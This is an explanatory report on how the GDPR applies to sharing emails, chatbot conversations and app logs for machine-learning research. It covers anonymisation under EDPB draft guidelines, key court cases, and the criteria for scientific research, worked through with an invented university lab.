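# Sharing personal digital records for machine-learning research under the GDPR

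## What counts as a personal digital record and which rules apply

Personal digital records are the communications and activity logs that people create when they use phones, computers and online services. They include emails, private messages, chatbot conversations, search and browsing histories, and phone and app usage logs. Machine-learning researchers want these records because they show what people write and do outside experiments. Nearly all of the records concern identifiable people, so their use in the EU falls under the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

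### The records and their uses

Developers need data to train models and to evaluate them. In training, they adjust a model until its outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a narrower task. In evaluation, they test the model on examples it has not seen. Training benefits from large amounts of data and can tolerate a fair amount of noise. A test set can be small, but its items must resemble real use. Researchers often want to publish their test sets because other teams need the same items to compare results.

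Email comes in long threads with dates, recipients and attachments. It is well suited to training models to summarise, draft and sort messages, and to building hard tests for assistants that must search a mailbox. For example, an assistant might have to find the message in which a supplier changed a delivery date and notice that a later message changed it back. Private messages are shorter and more informal, full of slang, dialect and switches between languages that edited text mostly lacks. A model trained on them handles informal writing better. They can also test whether a model can follow a group chat in which four people hold overlapping conversations, or spot a fraud that unfolds over weeks.

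Of all personal digital records, chatbot conversations most closely resemble the work that language models now do. Each contains a request, an answer and often the person's reaction, such as a complaint or a rephrased question. Developers can fine-tune models on the good exchanges and use the reactions as a rough signal of which answers failed. The requests alone can serve as a test set of what people really ask, which is seldom what researchers would have written themselves. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so the most realistic conversations tend to be the riskiest to share.

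Search histories contain queries and usually the results the person clicked. Clicks are an unreliable measure of relevance, but they can be collected without asking anyone to rate results. Developers train ranking systems on large numbers of clicks, then use held-back queries to test whether a new ranking puts the clicked page higher. Browsing histories also record the order in which someone visited pages, which is useful for recommendation systems and for software agents that operate websites. Phone and app logs may contain only events and times, such as an app opened at 23:14 and closed at 23:52, or an ignored notification. A model can learn from these sequences to predict the next action or to estimate when the owner sleeps. Testing the sleep estimate requires a second source, such as a sleep diary that the same volunteer kept.

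### The vocabulary of the regulation

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a human being whom someone has identified or could identify. That person is called the data subject. A person can be identified indirectly, through location data or an online identifier, so a lab that replaces names with participant codes and keeps the key still holds personal data. One record often has several data subjects. An email, for example, may concern its sender, its recipient and a colleague it mentions. Dead people are not data subjects, though member states may protect their data under national law.

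Processing means any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, consultation, alteration, disclosure and erasure. Training a model on personal data is therefore processing, and so is opening a file to delete the names in it. The regulation exempts what a person does in a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping ten years of messages on a phone, but the exemption does not cover a lab that copies those messages.

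The controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. These roles determine who answers for a breach, and researchers often get them wrong by asking who physically has the file. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, addresses the roles in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Under the draft, an organisation that helps to set the purpose and essential methods in a research protocol would normally be a controller, even if it never sees a record. Funding the research or advising on the protocol is not enough. The controller is generally the university rather than the individual researcher, unless the researcher has no affiliation.

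Every use of personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: the data subject's consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or a legitimate interest that the data subject's interests and rights do not outweigh. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interest, confirm that no basis ranks above another. Consent is therefore not the default, although research ethics committees sometimes treat it as one.

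### The principles, and why open datasets strain them

A legal basis is necessary but not sufficient. Article 5 adds seven principles that apply to every controller:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller has a legal basis, deals fairly with data subjects and lets them know what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation: it collects data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and does not go on to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes.
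- Data minimisation: it uses only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.
- Accuracy: it keeps data correct and, where necessary, up to date, and promptly erases or corrects what is wrong.
- Storage limitation: it keeps data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it protects data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
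- Accountability: it answers for all of the above and can demonstrate compliance.

The way machine-learning researchers usually share data is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation and data minimisation. They post a dataset on a public site under a licence that lets anyone use it for anything, and much of its value comes from uses they never thought of. This is a problem for personal data because "anything" is not a specified purpose, and without a specified purpose nobody can work out which data are necessary.

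App logs are a good example of the second problem. A team that wants to predict which app a person will open next may need only the type of app and the hour of the day. A sleep researcher needs times to the minute but could do without the app names, while someone studying health apps mainly needs the names. A file that serves all three has to hold more than any one of them needs. By contrast, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggests that developers limit their scraping, the automated copying of web pages, by defining precise collection criteria and considering synthetic data before they collect anything. The draft covers only private entities, but data minimisation applies equally to public universities.

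The GDPR presumes that further processing for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller has safeguards in place. This presumption helps a lab that wants to reuse its own data or share them with other scientists. It helps much less with an open download, because advertisers can take the data as easily as scientists can. According to the EDPB, a controller may keep data for future projects in a named area of research, but it cannot justify storing them only for "generic scientific research purposes".

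Whoever downloads a published dataset becomes a controller for their own use of it, but the publisher remains responsible for releasing it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute buys access to a survey company's contact list and becomes the controller for everything it does with the list afterwards, while the survey company remains responsible for providing it. Making data available is itself processing, so the publisher of an open dataset must justify the release without knowing who the recipients will be, and cannot recall copies once they are downloaded. The EDPB does not oppose sharing, and in the same draft it counts data that are "open to criticism" among the marks of genuine science. The difficulty comes from unrestricted reuse, and limiting access to identified researchers with a stated project eases much of it.

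### Who says what the law means

The GDPR is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so no national parliament has to pass it into domestic law. It leaves gaps for national law to fill, and research is one of the largest. The EDPB says there is "ample room" for further EU and national rules on research, and lists provisions in Denmark, Finland and Italy as examples of national exceptions to data subjects' rights. A university that relies on a public-interest task as its legal basis also needs a basis for that task in EU or national law. Universities in different countries can therefore face somewhat different rules for the same file.

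The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes the final decision on how to interpret the GDPR. National courts can refer questions of interpretation to it, and its answers bind courts and authorities across the Union. The principle that an organisation can be a controller without handling any data comes from one such case, the 2018 *Wirtschaftsakademie* judgment, about a company that ran a Facebook page. The CJEU has not yet ruled on most questions about training AI models, so people look to data protection authorities for guidance.

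Each member state has at least one independent data protection authority, which hears complaints, investigates, gives orders and imposes fines. Anyone bound by an authority's decision can challenge it in court. The EDPB brings these authorities together and can settle certain disputes between them with a binding decision. Its guidelines, which the GDPR describes as encouraging "consistent application", do not bind a court. A controller may depart from a guideline but would be wise to have a good reason, because the authorities that agreed on it will also handle any complaint.

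Draft guidelines carry even less weight. The EDPB "adopts" a draft for public consultation and later "adopts" the final version. Its April announcement that it had adopted guidelines on scientific research (EDPB, 2026) referred to the draft. The law firm Baker Botts, in *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026), notes that these guidelines will represent the board's authoritative interpretation only once they are final. The web-scraping guidelines of July 2026 and the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which address when data stop being personal, are also consultation versions.

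Draft guidelines take varying amounts of time to become final. The guidelines on legitimate interest took 25 months, from October 2024 to 10 November 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with the EU's law on online platforms, took twelve. At that pace, the research guidelines would become final between spring 2027 and spring 2028. Until then, they are the best available evidence of how the authorities read the law, and a researcher can reasonably follow them. A project that depends on a single permissive sentence in a draft takes more risk. It should also have an argument based on the regulation itself, and its file should record which version of the guidelines it used.

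The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and related laws, and the member states' governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. The proposal has no legal force, so a lab planning a release in December 2026 works under the current GDPR.

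### What a breach can cost

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines. Breaches of the principles, the rules on legal bases and special categories, data subjects' rights or the rules on sending data abroad carry a maximum of €20 million or, for an undertaking (broadly, a business), 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Breaches of most organisational duties of controllers and processors, such as security measures, carry a maximum of €10 million or, for an undertaking, 2% of that turnover if higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €80 million for training on personal data without a legal basis. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its authority may fine public bodies, so a public university could face the full fine in one country and none in another.

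Actual fines on public bodies are far below the maximums. *GDPR Enforcement in Public Sector & Education* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports 270 fines on public and educational bodies in 25 countries by May 2025, totalling more than €29.3 million. The average is about €109,000, but the group ranges from mayors and police officers to universities, so the average is a poor guide to the fine for any one of them. A third of the fines (90) were for an insufficient legal basis. A fine may not be the worst outcome for a research group, because an authority can also order it to stop using the data, which can end a project. People who suffer damage, including non-material damage, can claim compensation, and where several controllers are responsible for the same harmful processing, each is liable to the victim for the full amount.

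### An invented lab and its decisions

An invented case illustrates these rules. A lab at a public university in the EU holds app-usage logs and a total of 200,000 chatbot conversations from 1,000 adult volunteers, each of whom supplied both kinds of record. The lab wants to fine-tune a language model on this material, share the data with a second university and a company in the United States, and publish 2,000 of the conversations as a test set.

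The university is the controller. A cloud provider that stores the files on the university's instructions is a processor. The second university becomes a separate controller if it runs its own study with the data, or a joint controller if the two universities design one study together. The company would be a processor if it labelled conversations to the lab's specification, but a controller if it used them to improve its own product. The lab therefore has to justify sharing the data with each of them separately.

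The June 2026 checklist, the EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), has researchers establish first that their project is scientific. One question comes even earlier, because the answer could make the rest unnecessary. In order, the lab has to decide:

1. whether any of the material is anonymous, in which case the GDPR does not apply to it;
2. whether each planned use counts as scientific research, the company's use included;
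3. which legal basis supports the fine-tuning, each of the two handovers and the publication;
4. how to treat special categories of data, such as remarks about health or religion, and the people other than the volunteers who appear in the conversations;
5. whether it obtained the records properly, what it told the volunteers or must still tell them, and whether separate rules on the confidentiality of communications apply;
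6. what to remove from the conversations, and what to blur in the logs, before anything leaves the building;
7. who gets access and on what terms, from a copy under contract to a secure processing environment or an open download;
8. whether the records may go to the United States, and with what protection;
9. whether the fine-tuned model can reproduce personal data from its training, and whether the lab may release it.

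## Deciding whether a dataset is personal or anonymous

Few labs that hold emails, conversations or detailed logs can show that their records are anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. Data are legally personal if they relate to a person whom someone could identify by means reasonably likely to be used. Otherwise, they are anonymous. Most of the difficulty arises because the same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another.

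### Relating to a person and identifying one

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A private message relates to its author by content. Location data that a taxi firm collects only to plan routes relate to its drivers by effect if a manager could use the data to see who is taking a break. Group statistics can also relate to an individual if someone can work back from the totals to that person.

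According to the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits. The draft also describes websites that send an advertising company the pages each visitor viewed and a pseudonym computed from the visitor's device settings, but no names. The company can still follow a visitor from site to site and choose their adverts, so the visitor is identifiable to the company.

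Data can be anonymous even if some chance of identification remains. The CJEU disregards a means of identification when the risk is insignificant in practice, because identification would be impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or would break the law. The EDPB qualifies this in several ways. A company without the skill to re-identify people could hire someone who has it. A lack of motive to identify people is weak evidence that it won't happen, since motives change and identification can be accidental. A controller can generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence that those concerned do not. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition and can only complement technical measures. AI agents also make it easier to search for and combine information, so a sound assessment can go out of date.

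Replacing names with codes usually produces pseudonymised data, which remain personal for the controller because it can link them to a person using information it keeps separately, such as a key. Anonymous data cannot realistically be linked to a person, by a key or any other means. Deleting the key may not make a dataset anonymous, because the content of a conversation can identify its author. Until September 2025, it was less clear whether a recipient without the key also held personal data.

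### EDPS v SRB: coded comments about a failed bank

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of winding up Banco Popular Español under a special procedure called resolution. Deloitte assessed for the SRB whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in an ordinary insolvency. The SRB then asked the people affected to comment on its preliminary compensation decision.

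Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, describes how the SRB collected comments and shared them with Deloitte. People registered with proof of identity, then commented through an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-character code. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. In June 2019, after filtering out duplicates, it sent Deloitte the 1,104 comments about the valuation through a secure server. Deloitte saw the comments and their codes but never the registration data, and only the SRB could connect a code to a name.

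The SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and several participants complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions. The EDPS found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB should have named it as a recipient. In 2023 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that decision, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The EDPS appealed. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, but the CJEU interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

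The CJEU set the General Court's judgment aside on 4 September 2025. It held that the comments related to their authors, because an opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it. The same reasoning covers most of what people write in messages and to chatbots. But the court rejected the EDPS's argument that coded data are personal for everyone as long as a key exists. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), pseudonymisation may in some circumstances prevent anyone but the controller from identifying the data subject. The same comments can therefore be personal data for the sender, which has the key, but not for an independent recipient that has no key and no other way to identify the commenters.

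The SRB still had to tell participants that Deloitte would receive their comments. The controller that collects the data owes the data subject a duty to name recipients, and that duty applies at the time of collection. The SRB could identify every participant at that time, so the duty applied whether or not the comments would be personal data in Deloitte's hands. Likewise, a lab cannot leave a partner out of its privacy notice on the grounds that the partner will receive only coded files.

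The court did not find that Deloitte's copy was anonymous, and it sent the case back to the General Court. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, draws two conditions from the judgment. The recipient must be unable to undo the protective measures, and those measures must stop it from identifying people by other means, such as cross-checking with other data. In her reading, anyone who claims that the data are anonymous must show that they are. Chiara adds that the recipient must not pass the data to others who could identify the people in them. Stalla-Bourdillon also criticises the court for considering only the expected recipient and ignoring anyone who might break in.

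### Processors and public release

A recipient can rely on its own inability to identify people only if it acts independently. Data that are personal for a controller are also personal for its processor. Otherwise, the EDPB reasons, controllers could escape the GDPR by outsourcing their work. In one of its examples, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for both firms. In another, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to a research institute that decides for itself what to study. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying the patients.

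The EDPS argued that Deloitte was the SRB's processor, but the CJEU did not rule on the point. Under the draft guidelines, if Deloitte had analysed the comments on the SRB's behalf, they would have been personal data for Deloitte, however well the codes concealed who wrote them.

Publishing data widens the test to everyone likely to obtain it. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*, known as *OC v Commission*, concerned a press release in which OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, accused a scientist of research fraud without naming her. The release described her as a young Greek woman whose father worked at the university involved, and included that her project had a grant of around €1.1 million and a network of more than 40 researchers. A German journalist worked out who she was, but the General Court held that she was not identifiable from the release.

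The CJEU overturned that ruling. According to the EDPB's summary, the court reasoned that a press release is meant for journalists, including investigative journalists with better research skills than the average person, so the test had to take account of what they could find out. In October 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000, according to the case record kept by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025). The claim also concerned the presumption of innocence, so the award was not for identification alone. The case is a concern for labs that want to publish conversations, because five or six ordinary details were enough to identify her and most long conversations with a chatbot contain more.

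### The EDPB's draft method

The draft *Guidelines 02/2026* would replace a 2014 opinion, but a controller that properly assessed a dataset under that opinion need not repeat the assessment. The guidelines describe two approaches. In the contextual approach, which follows the legal test, the assessor considers what each relevant person or organisation could realistically do to identify people in the data. The assessor may overlook someone's capabilities and wrongly call the data anonymous. In the simplified approach, the assessor considers whether identification is possible at all, regardless of who receives the data, and is more likely to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB suggests that a controller might start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if it finds a possible method of identification.

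Either way, the controller tests the data against three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of attributes that belongs to one individual.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same individual in another dataset.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an individual from the data.

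A "record" here means everything in the dataset that is known to concern the same person, even if it takes up thousands of rows. Six months of app logs under one participant code form a single record, which is almost certain to be unique. The lab can shorten its records by removing the codes, but only if nobody can tell from the conversations themselves which ones came from the same volunteer.

The draft illustrates linkage with a hypothetical board game shop that strips names from its purchase records. As PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes the example, customers also list their games on a public website. If the shop's records match those lists, the data fail the criterion even though the shop's file contains no name or email address. Emails and private messages are more exposed to linkage because every recipient may hold an exact copy.

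Inference needs more care, because research is supposed to produce conclusions about people. If a survey shows that green is a popular colour, someone might guess that Connor likes green, but that guess is based on the population, not on Connor's own data. The EDPB's test compares two versions of the anonymised dataset, one produced from all the original data and one produced without Connor's. If the conclusion about Connor follows equally well from both, it does not depend on his data. A phone's location track that shows every night at one residential building and every working day at one office reveals its owner's home and workplace. That conclusion comes from the owner's own record, so the data fail the test.

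Data that meet all three criteria can safely count as anonymous. Data that fail any of them need further analysis. If a record is unique, the controller asks whether someone could use it, alone or with linked data, to single out the individual. If a record links to another dataset, the controller tests the combined information against the criteria again. A dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so one identifiable person brings the whole file under the GDPR unless the controller separates the personal part.

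One of the EDPB's examples shows how a dataset that fails a test for anonymity can still be anonymous because of its context. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and has deleted the original data. Anyone who knew these three facts about a patient, and that the patient was in the table, could link the patient to a diagnosis. The institute accepts that the table might leak through an error or a hack. But it reasons that the people who know who took part, mainly friends and family, are extremely unlikely to receive the leaked table, while those who might receive it would not know who took part.

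Whether data are anonymous can also depend on the sender's security. In another example, a media company wants to share a dataset with a public authority but keep the information needed to identify people in it. The data would be anonymous for the authority, but not for hackers who could intercept them and also break into the company's poorly protected servers. The company therefore decides to improve its security before testing again whether the data are anonymous.

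### Estimating how many people match

A simple calculation gives a first idea of how quickly ordinary details narrow the field. Suppose a reader of a conversation learns four things about its author. If the attributes are unrelated, the expected number of people who share all of them is the size of the population, N, multiplied by the frequency of each attribute:

expected matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

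In a city of one million people, an attribute shared by 1 in 50 narrows the group to 20,000. Adding attributes shared by 1 in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 narrows it to 1,000, then 100, then one person.

Even if the expected number of matching residents is one, the author may not be unique. The chance that none of the other 999,999 residents matches is about 37%. One more attribute, shared by 1 in 10 residents, raises that chance to about 90%.

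Assuming that attributes are unrelated can make the estimated number of matches too low or too high. Suppose the 1-in-50 attribute is being a nurse and the 1-in-10 attribute is using a phone at four in the morning. If 4 in 10 nurses do so because of night shifts, the expected number of matches rises from one to four. If another attribute is being over 75, there may be hardly any matches, because few nurses are that old. A lab that has population data on the combination should count the matches instead of multiplying.

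A reader's prior knowledge can matter more than any single attribute. Someone who knows that the author was one of 1,000 volunteers starts with N = 1,000. If the volunteers resemble the population, the first two attributes alone leave about one person. This is why the institute's argument depended heavily on who knew that a patient was in the table. The calculation estimates whether the attributes distinguish a person, but the legal question also includes whether somebody can find out who has them.

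### Criticism of the draft

The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and appears not to have published a final version by early December. Much of the criticism concerns how to apply the draft. Piwik PRO, which sells web analytics software, points out that the draft sets no numerical risk thresholds. The company also finds it unclear how much weight to give to criminals, rogue employees and hypothetical future transfers, or when distinguishing a record amounts to identifying a person. The commentary *Context Is Not a Loophole* supports the contextual test but says the draft leaves too much uncertainty about how to use it in practice.

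The dispute about unique records is older than the draft. At an EDPB (2026) event for interested parties, some participants discussing online advertising wanted the EDPB to reconsider whether singling someone out should count as identification. Others insisted that online identifiers are personal data because companies use them to target individuals. The example of the advertising company's pseudonyms puts the draft closer to the second view. Even so, *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the room the draft leaves for data about individuals to be anonymous. A record may be unique without giving its holder any realistic way to treat the person differently.

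One privacy concern is that data could lose their protection simply by moving to a recipient that says it cannot identify anyone. *Context Is Not a Loophole* replies that the test still depends on who can realistically identify people. That is a fair answer in principle, but the assessor has to know what the recipient can do. Chatzitheodorou (2026), in *It's all 'relative'*, gives a hard case from genetics. A controller can keep a dataset away from a participant's relatives, but someone else could still use the relatives' genetic data to identify the participant. People who took part in the same email thread pose a similar problem.

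Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports criticism that the EDPB was inconsistent in accepting anonymisation backed by contracts for the search data Google must share with rivals. In the letter, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), warned that these measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances, so a lab should not treat them as a template.

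For researchers, the complaint about uncertainty matters most in practice, because two careful reviewers could apply the draft to the same logs and disagree. A threshold for the number of matches would not fully solve this, since the same attributes reveal far more to someone who knows who took part. A lab that claims anonymity should instead write down whom it considered, what information they could obtain and why it ruled out each route to identification.

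### The invented lab's data

Suppose the lab has replaced the volunteers' names with random codes and kept the key, and that the conversations mention jobs, towns, illnesses and relatives. The results differ by recipient:

| Recipient | Whose means of identification count | Conversations | App-usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | The university's | Personal | Personal |
| Cloud provider | The university's, because the provider is a processor | Personal | Personal |
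| Second university, running its own study | Its own, and those of anyone likely to receive the data from it | Personal | Possibly anonymous, if the lab removes enough detail |
| US company, labelling for the lab | The university's, because the company is a processor | Personal | Personal |
| US company, improving its own product | Its own, and those of anyone likely to receive the data from it | Personal | Probably personal |
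| The public | Those of anyone likely to obtain the data, including skilled investigators | Personal, unless all 2,000 published conversations pass | No release planned |

The argument for anonymity is strongest for the second university, but only for the logs. The lab could reduce them to the type of app and the hour of the day. Many volunteers' records would still be unique, so the file would fail No Record Isolation, and the lab would have to consider the context. To identify a volunteer, a researcher at the second university would need another source showing the same pattern of use. If the group has no such source, does not know who volunteered and will not pass the file on, the risk may well be insignificant. This argument no longer holds if the group has also collected sleep diaries from the same volunteers.

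If the two universities design one study together, the lab would be wise to treat the shared logs as personal data rather than count on this argument. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that the UK's data protection authority does not let joint controllers rely on the recipient's separate perspective. UK guidance does not bind an EU lab, but the EDPB's draft does not clearly settle the point.

Whether the data is anonymous to the US company depends largely on what other data the company already holds. If it makes one of the apps in the logs, it may have its own record of when each customer opened the app, and could match that record to the logs by exact times. If it runs the chatbot that the volunteers used, it may be able to find the original conversations, and the accounts behind them, by searching for a sentence. A contract that forbids this would help, but would not by itself make the data anonymous.

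The test set is the hardest to defend as anonymous. The lab can remove the participant codes and obvious names, but it cannot control who reads the conversations or what those readers know. Even if only one of the 2,000 conversations describes a rare illness in a small town, the set still contains personal data. The lab should therefore plan on the GDPR applying to the publication. It should also tell the volunteers about both universities and the company, even if it concludes that the logs will be anonymous when those organisations receive them.

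## Showing that a project counts as scientific research

Most of the hypothetical lab's material is personal data, so the lab must next determine whether each planned use is scientific research. The GDPR has looser rules for research than for most other purposes. A controller can reuse data for research without showing that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, keep the data longer than the original purpose required, and refuse some requests to erase the data or stop using them.

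All of this depends on the safeguards that Article 89 requires. According to the EDPB, researchers should use anonymous data if that would serve the purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data. They may use directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Riskier projects may also need ethical oversight, confidentiality agreements or a secure processing environment. Even if its science is good, a lab cannot rely on the research rules if it leaves names in a set of emails when codes would have been enough.

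### The six factors

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Under recital 159, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, the term has a broad meaning that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The EDPB accepts this but adds that the term "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning", and that the controller has to demonstrate its scientific purpose. Its draft *Guidelines 1/2026* set out six factors:

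- Method: the team works systematically, for example from a research plan, and tests a hypothesis. Exploratory work can have a stated objective instead.
- Ethics: the team follows the ethical standards of its field, which cover matters such as consent to take part, transparency and oversight.
- Verifiability: other people can criticise the hypotheses, methods, data and conclusions, normally after peer review. The team shares its results now or later, though it may protect trade secrets.
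- Independence: the researchers choose their own questions and methods and are free to publish. They have academic qualifications or proven experience, or work under someone who does.
- Aims: the work is meant to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. It may also serve a commercial interest.
- Contribution: the work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways. A grant reviewer's assessment can help to show this.

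The EDPB presumes that a project meeting all six factors is scientific research. If a project does not meet all six, the controller has to justify calling it scientific research, and the justification is stronger the more factors the project meets. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the GDPR itself creates no such presumption, so a court would not have to apply it.

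### Three companies

In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up called GSPM AI wants to study bias in generative AI models. It applies for a grant from a foundation that requires established scientific methods, ethical review and public results, but leaves the hypotheses and methods to the researchers. A university faculty joins the project and supplies qualified researchers, and the university's ethics board reviews the plan. The partners then publish a peer-reviewed paper. The project qualifies as scientific research even though GSPM AI may use the results commercially. Most of the evidence comes from outside the company, so a reviewer can easily check it. The EDPB does not discuss the contribution factor separately in this example, which suggests that it does not apply its own list mechanically.

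In another example, a retailer analyses what its online customers buy, how often they visit and how many return. Its marketing staff do the analysis to inform marketing strategy, and nobody outside the company reviews it or sees the results. The EDPB concludes that this is not scientific research. More sophisticated statistics would help the retailer with the method factor but would do little for the other factors.

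The draft has no example of a company that trains a commercial model and refuses to document it, so this analysis is not the EDPB's own. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on its customers' conversations and publishes nothing about the data, the training or the tests. Its engineers probably meet the method factor, because they run controlled experiments and compare the results. Their experience counts towards independence, but they are not free to publish, and their questions may be determined by the product plan. The project clearly fails on verifiability, because a team may withhold trade secrets but this company shares nothing. That also makes it hard to show an aim of adding to general knowledge. The company could argue that it applies existing knowledge in new ways, but it would struggle to prove this without documentation. The training is therefore probably not scientific research.

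The training could still be lawful under the ordinary rules. In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB treats legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for private developers of generative AI, subject to the usual conditions. The company could also run a separate study that qualifies as scientific research, such as a published investigation of how often the model's output contains made-up facts, and apply the research rules only to the data used in that study.

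### Reusing data and passing them on

A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose normally has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The controller considers how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect data subjects and what safeguards it has. A controller that reuses data for scientific research can skip this test. The exemption does not cover reusing research data for other purposes, so a lab that collected conversations for research must apply the test before using them in a product.

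The controller still has to check its legal basis. In an EDPB example, a private institute relies on legitimate interest to collect public social media posts and study how people write a dialect. It later wants to use the posts to develop a spelling app, and then to study how the app's users improve. The institute needs no compatibility test, but it has to weigh the interests again before relying on legitimate interest for the app. Consent is harder to reuse for a new study, because the study may go beyond what people agreed to.

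A lab should record a legal basis for the new use, although some researchers consider this second check redundant. Under Recital 50, compatible reuse needs no separate legal basis, and Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026) ask in *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026* what the extra assessment adds. The recital's wording favours them, but unlike Article 6, recitals are not binding.

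The exemption also applies when one controller gives data to another for the recipient's own research. Neither has to apply the compatibility test, even if the provider collected the data for an unrelated reason. Each still needs its own legal basis and, for special categories of data, its own exception under Article 9. Suppose the maker of a bus timetable app gives its usage logs to a public university. The university may have a legal task to carry out research, but that task does not cover the app maker, which might rely on legitimate interests instead. The app maker should ask for the research plan before sending the logs, because the exemption applies only if the recipient's purpose is scientific.

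Sant and colleagues find the data provider's position too uncertain. A university may have a clear legal basis for studying patient records, while the hospital that collected them for treatment does not know on what basis it can disclose them. Sant and colleagues ask the EDPB for worked examples, including one about data collected before anyone had a research project in mind. Companies with years of old logs have much the same problem.

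### Storage and research repositories

Article 5 allows a controller to keep identifiable data after the original purpose has ended if it will use them solely for research, archiving in the public interest or statistics. A research team can usually keep its data for as long as others may need to check the results. It can also keep them for later projects in a named area of research, but "research in general" is too vague a purpose. The EDPB also expects the later research to be reasonably foreseeable. The team does not need a complete research plan, but it should explain how it expects to use the data and must regularly review whether it still needs them.

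The draft's examples of research areas include oncology and criminology. By analogy, "machine learning" is probably too broad for a chatbot dataset, while "how well language models understand informal requests" is probably specific enough. A lab with that purpose would have good reason to keep the wording of the requests but little reason to keep the volunteers' locations.

Sant and colleagues want clearer criteria for keeping data after the analysis ends. One of their suggestions is already useful. A team could keep the fixed version of the data behind its published analysis and delete unnecessary working copies.

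A general-purpose dataset is hard to justify under these rules, but a research repository can serve many of the same uses. The EDPB accepts that running a repository can itself be a scientific research purpose. Its example is an education agency that is legally required to make pupil data available for research. The agency holds pseudonymised grades and staff notes on pupils' behaviour and wellbeing. Researchers apply with a plan stating which data they need and why. They must be qualified, sign confidentiality agreements and make their results public, and they need ethical approval to see health data. They work in a secure processing environment and can download only aggregated data that contain no personal data.

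Many unrelated studies could use the same records in this way, because each has to state its purpose before it gets access.

### Objections to the draft

The consultation on the draft closed on 25 June 2026, and the EDPB appears not to have adopted a final text by early December. Many of the objections concern the six factors. Sant and colleagues argue that several of these factors require a judgment of the research's merit, which should be left to scientists, and that this threatens the freedom of research protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Curiosity-driven research, for example, may have no foreseeable benefit to society.

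Industry has related complaints. The *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (CIPL, 2026), from a think tank funded partly by more than 80 member companies, objects that EU legislation does not make peer review or independence part of the definition of research. CIPL also says that researchers and ethics bodies, not data protection authorities, should judge "wellbeing". It asks the EDPB to confirm that the method factor allows for AI research in which hypotheses change as the work develops. The draft's allowance for exploratory work probably covers this already.

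CIPL also wants an example of research by people with a company background. The draft includes a drug company's clinical trial, but in its only example about AI models, the qualified researchers come from a university. A company with a good research team of its own would learn little from that example. CIPL suggests that companies could show verifiability through patents, published benchmarks and conference presentations. That seems reasonable but would not help the company with the undocumented model, because all of these involve disclosing something.

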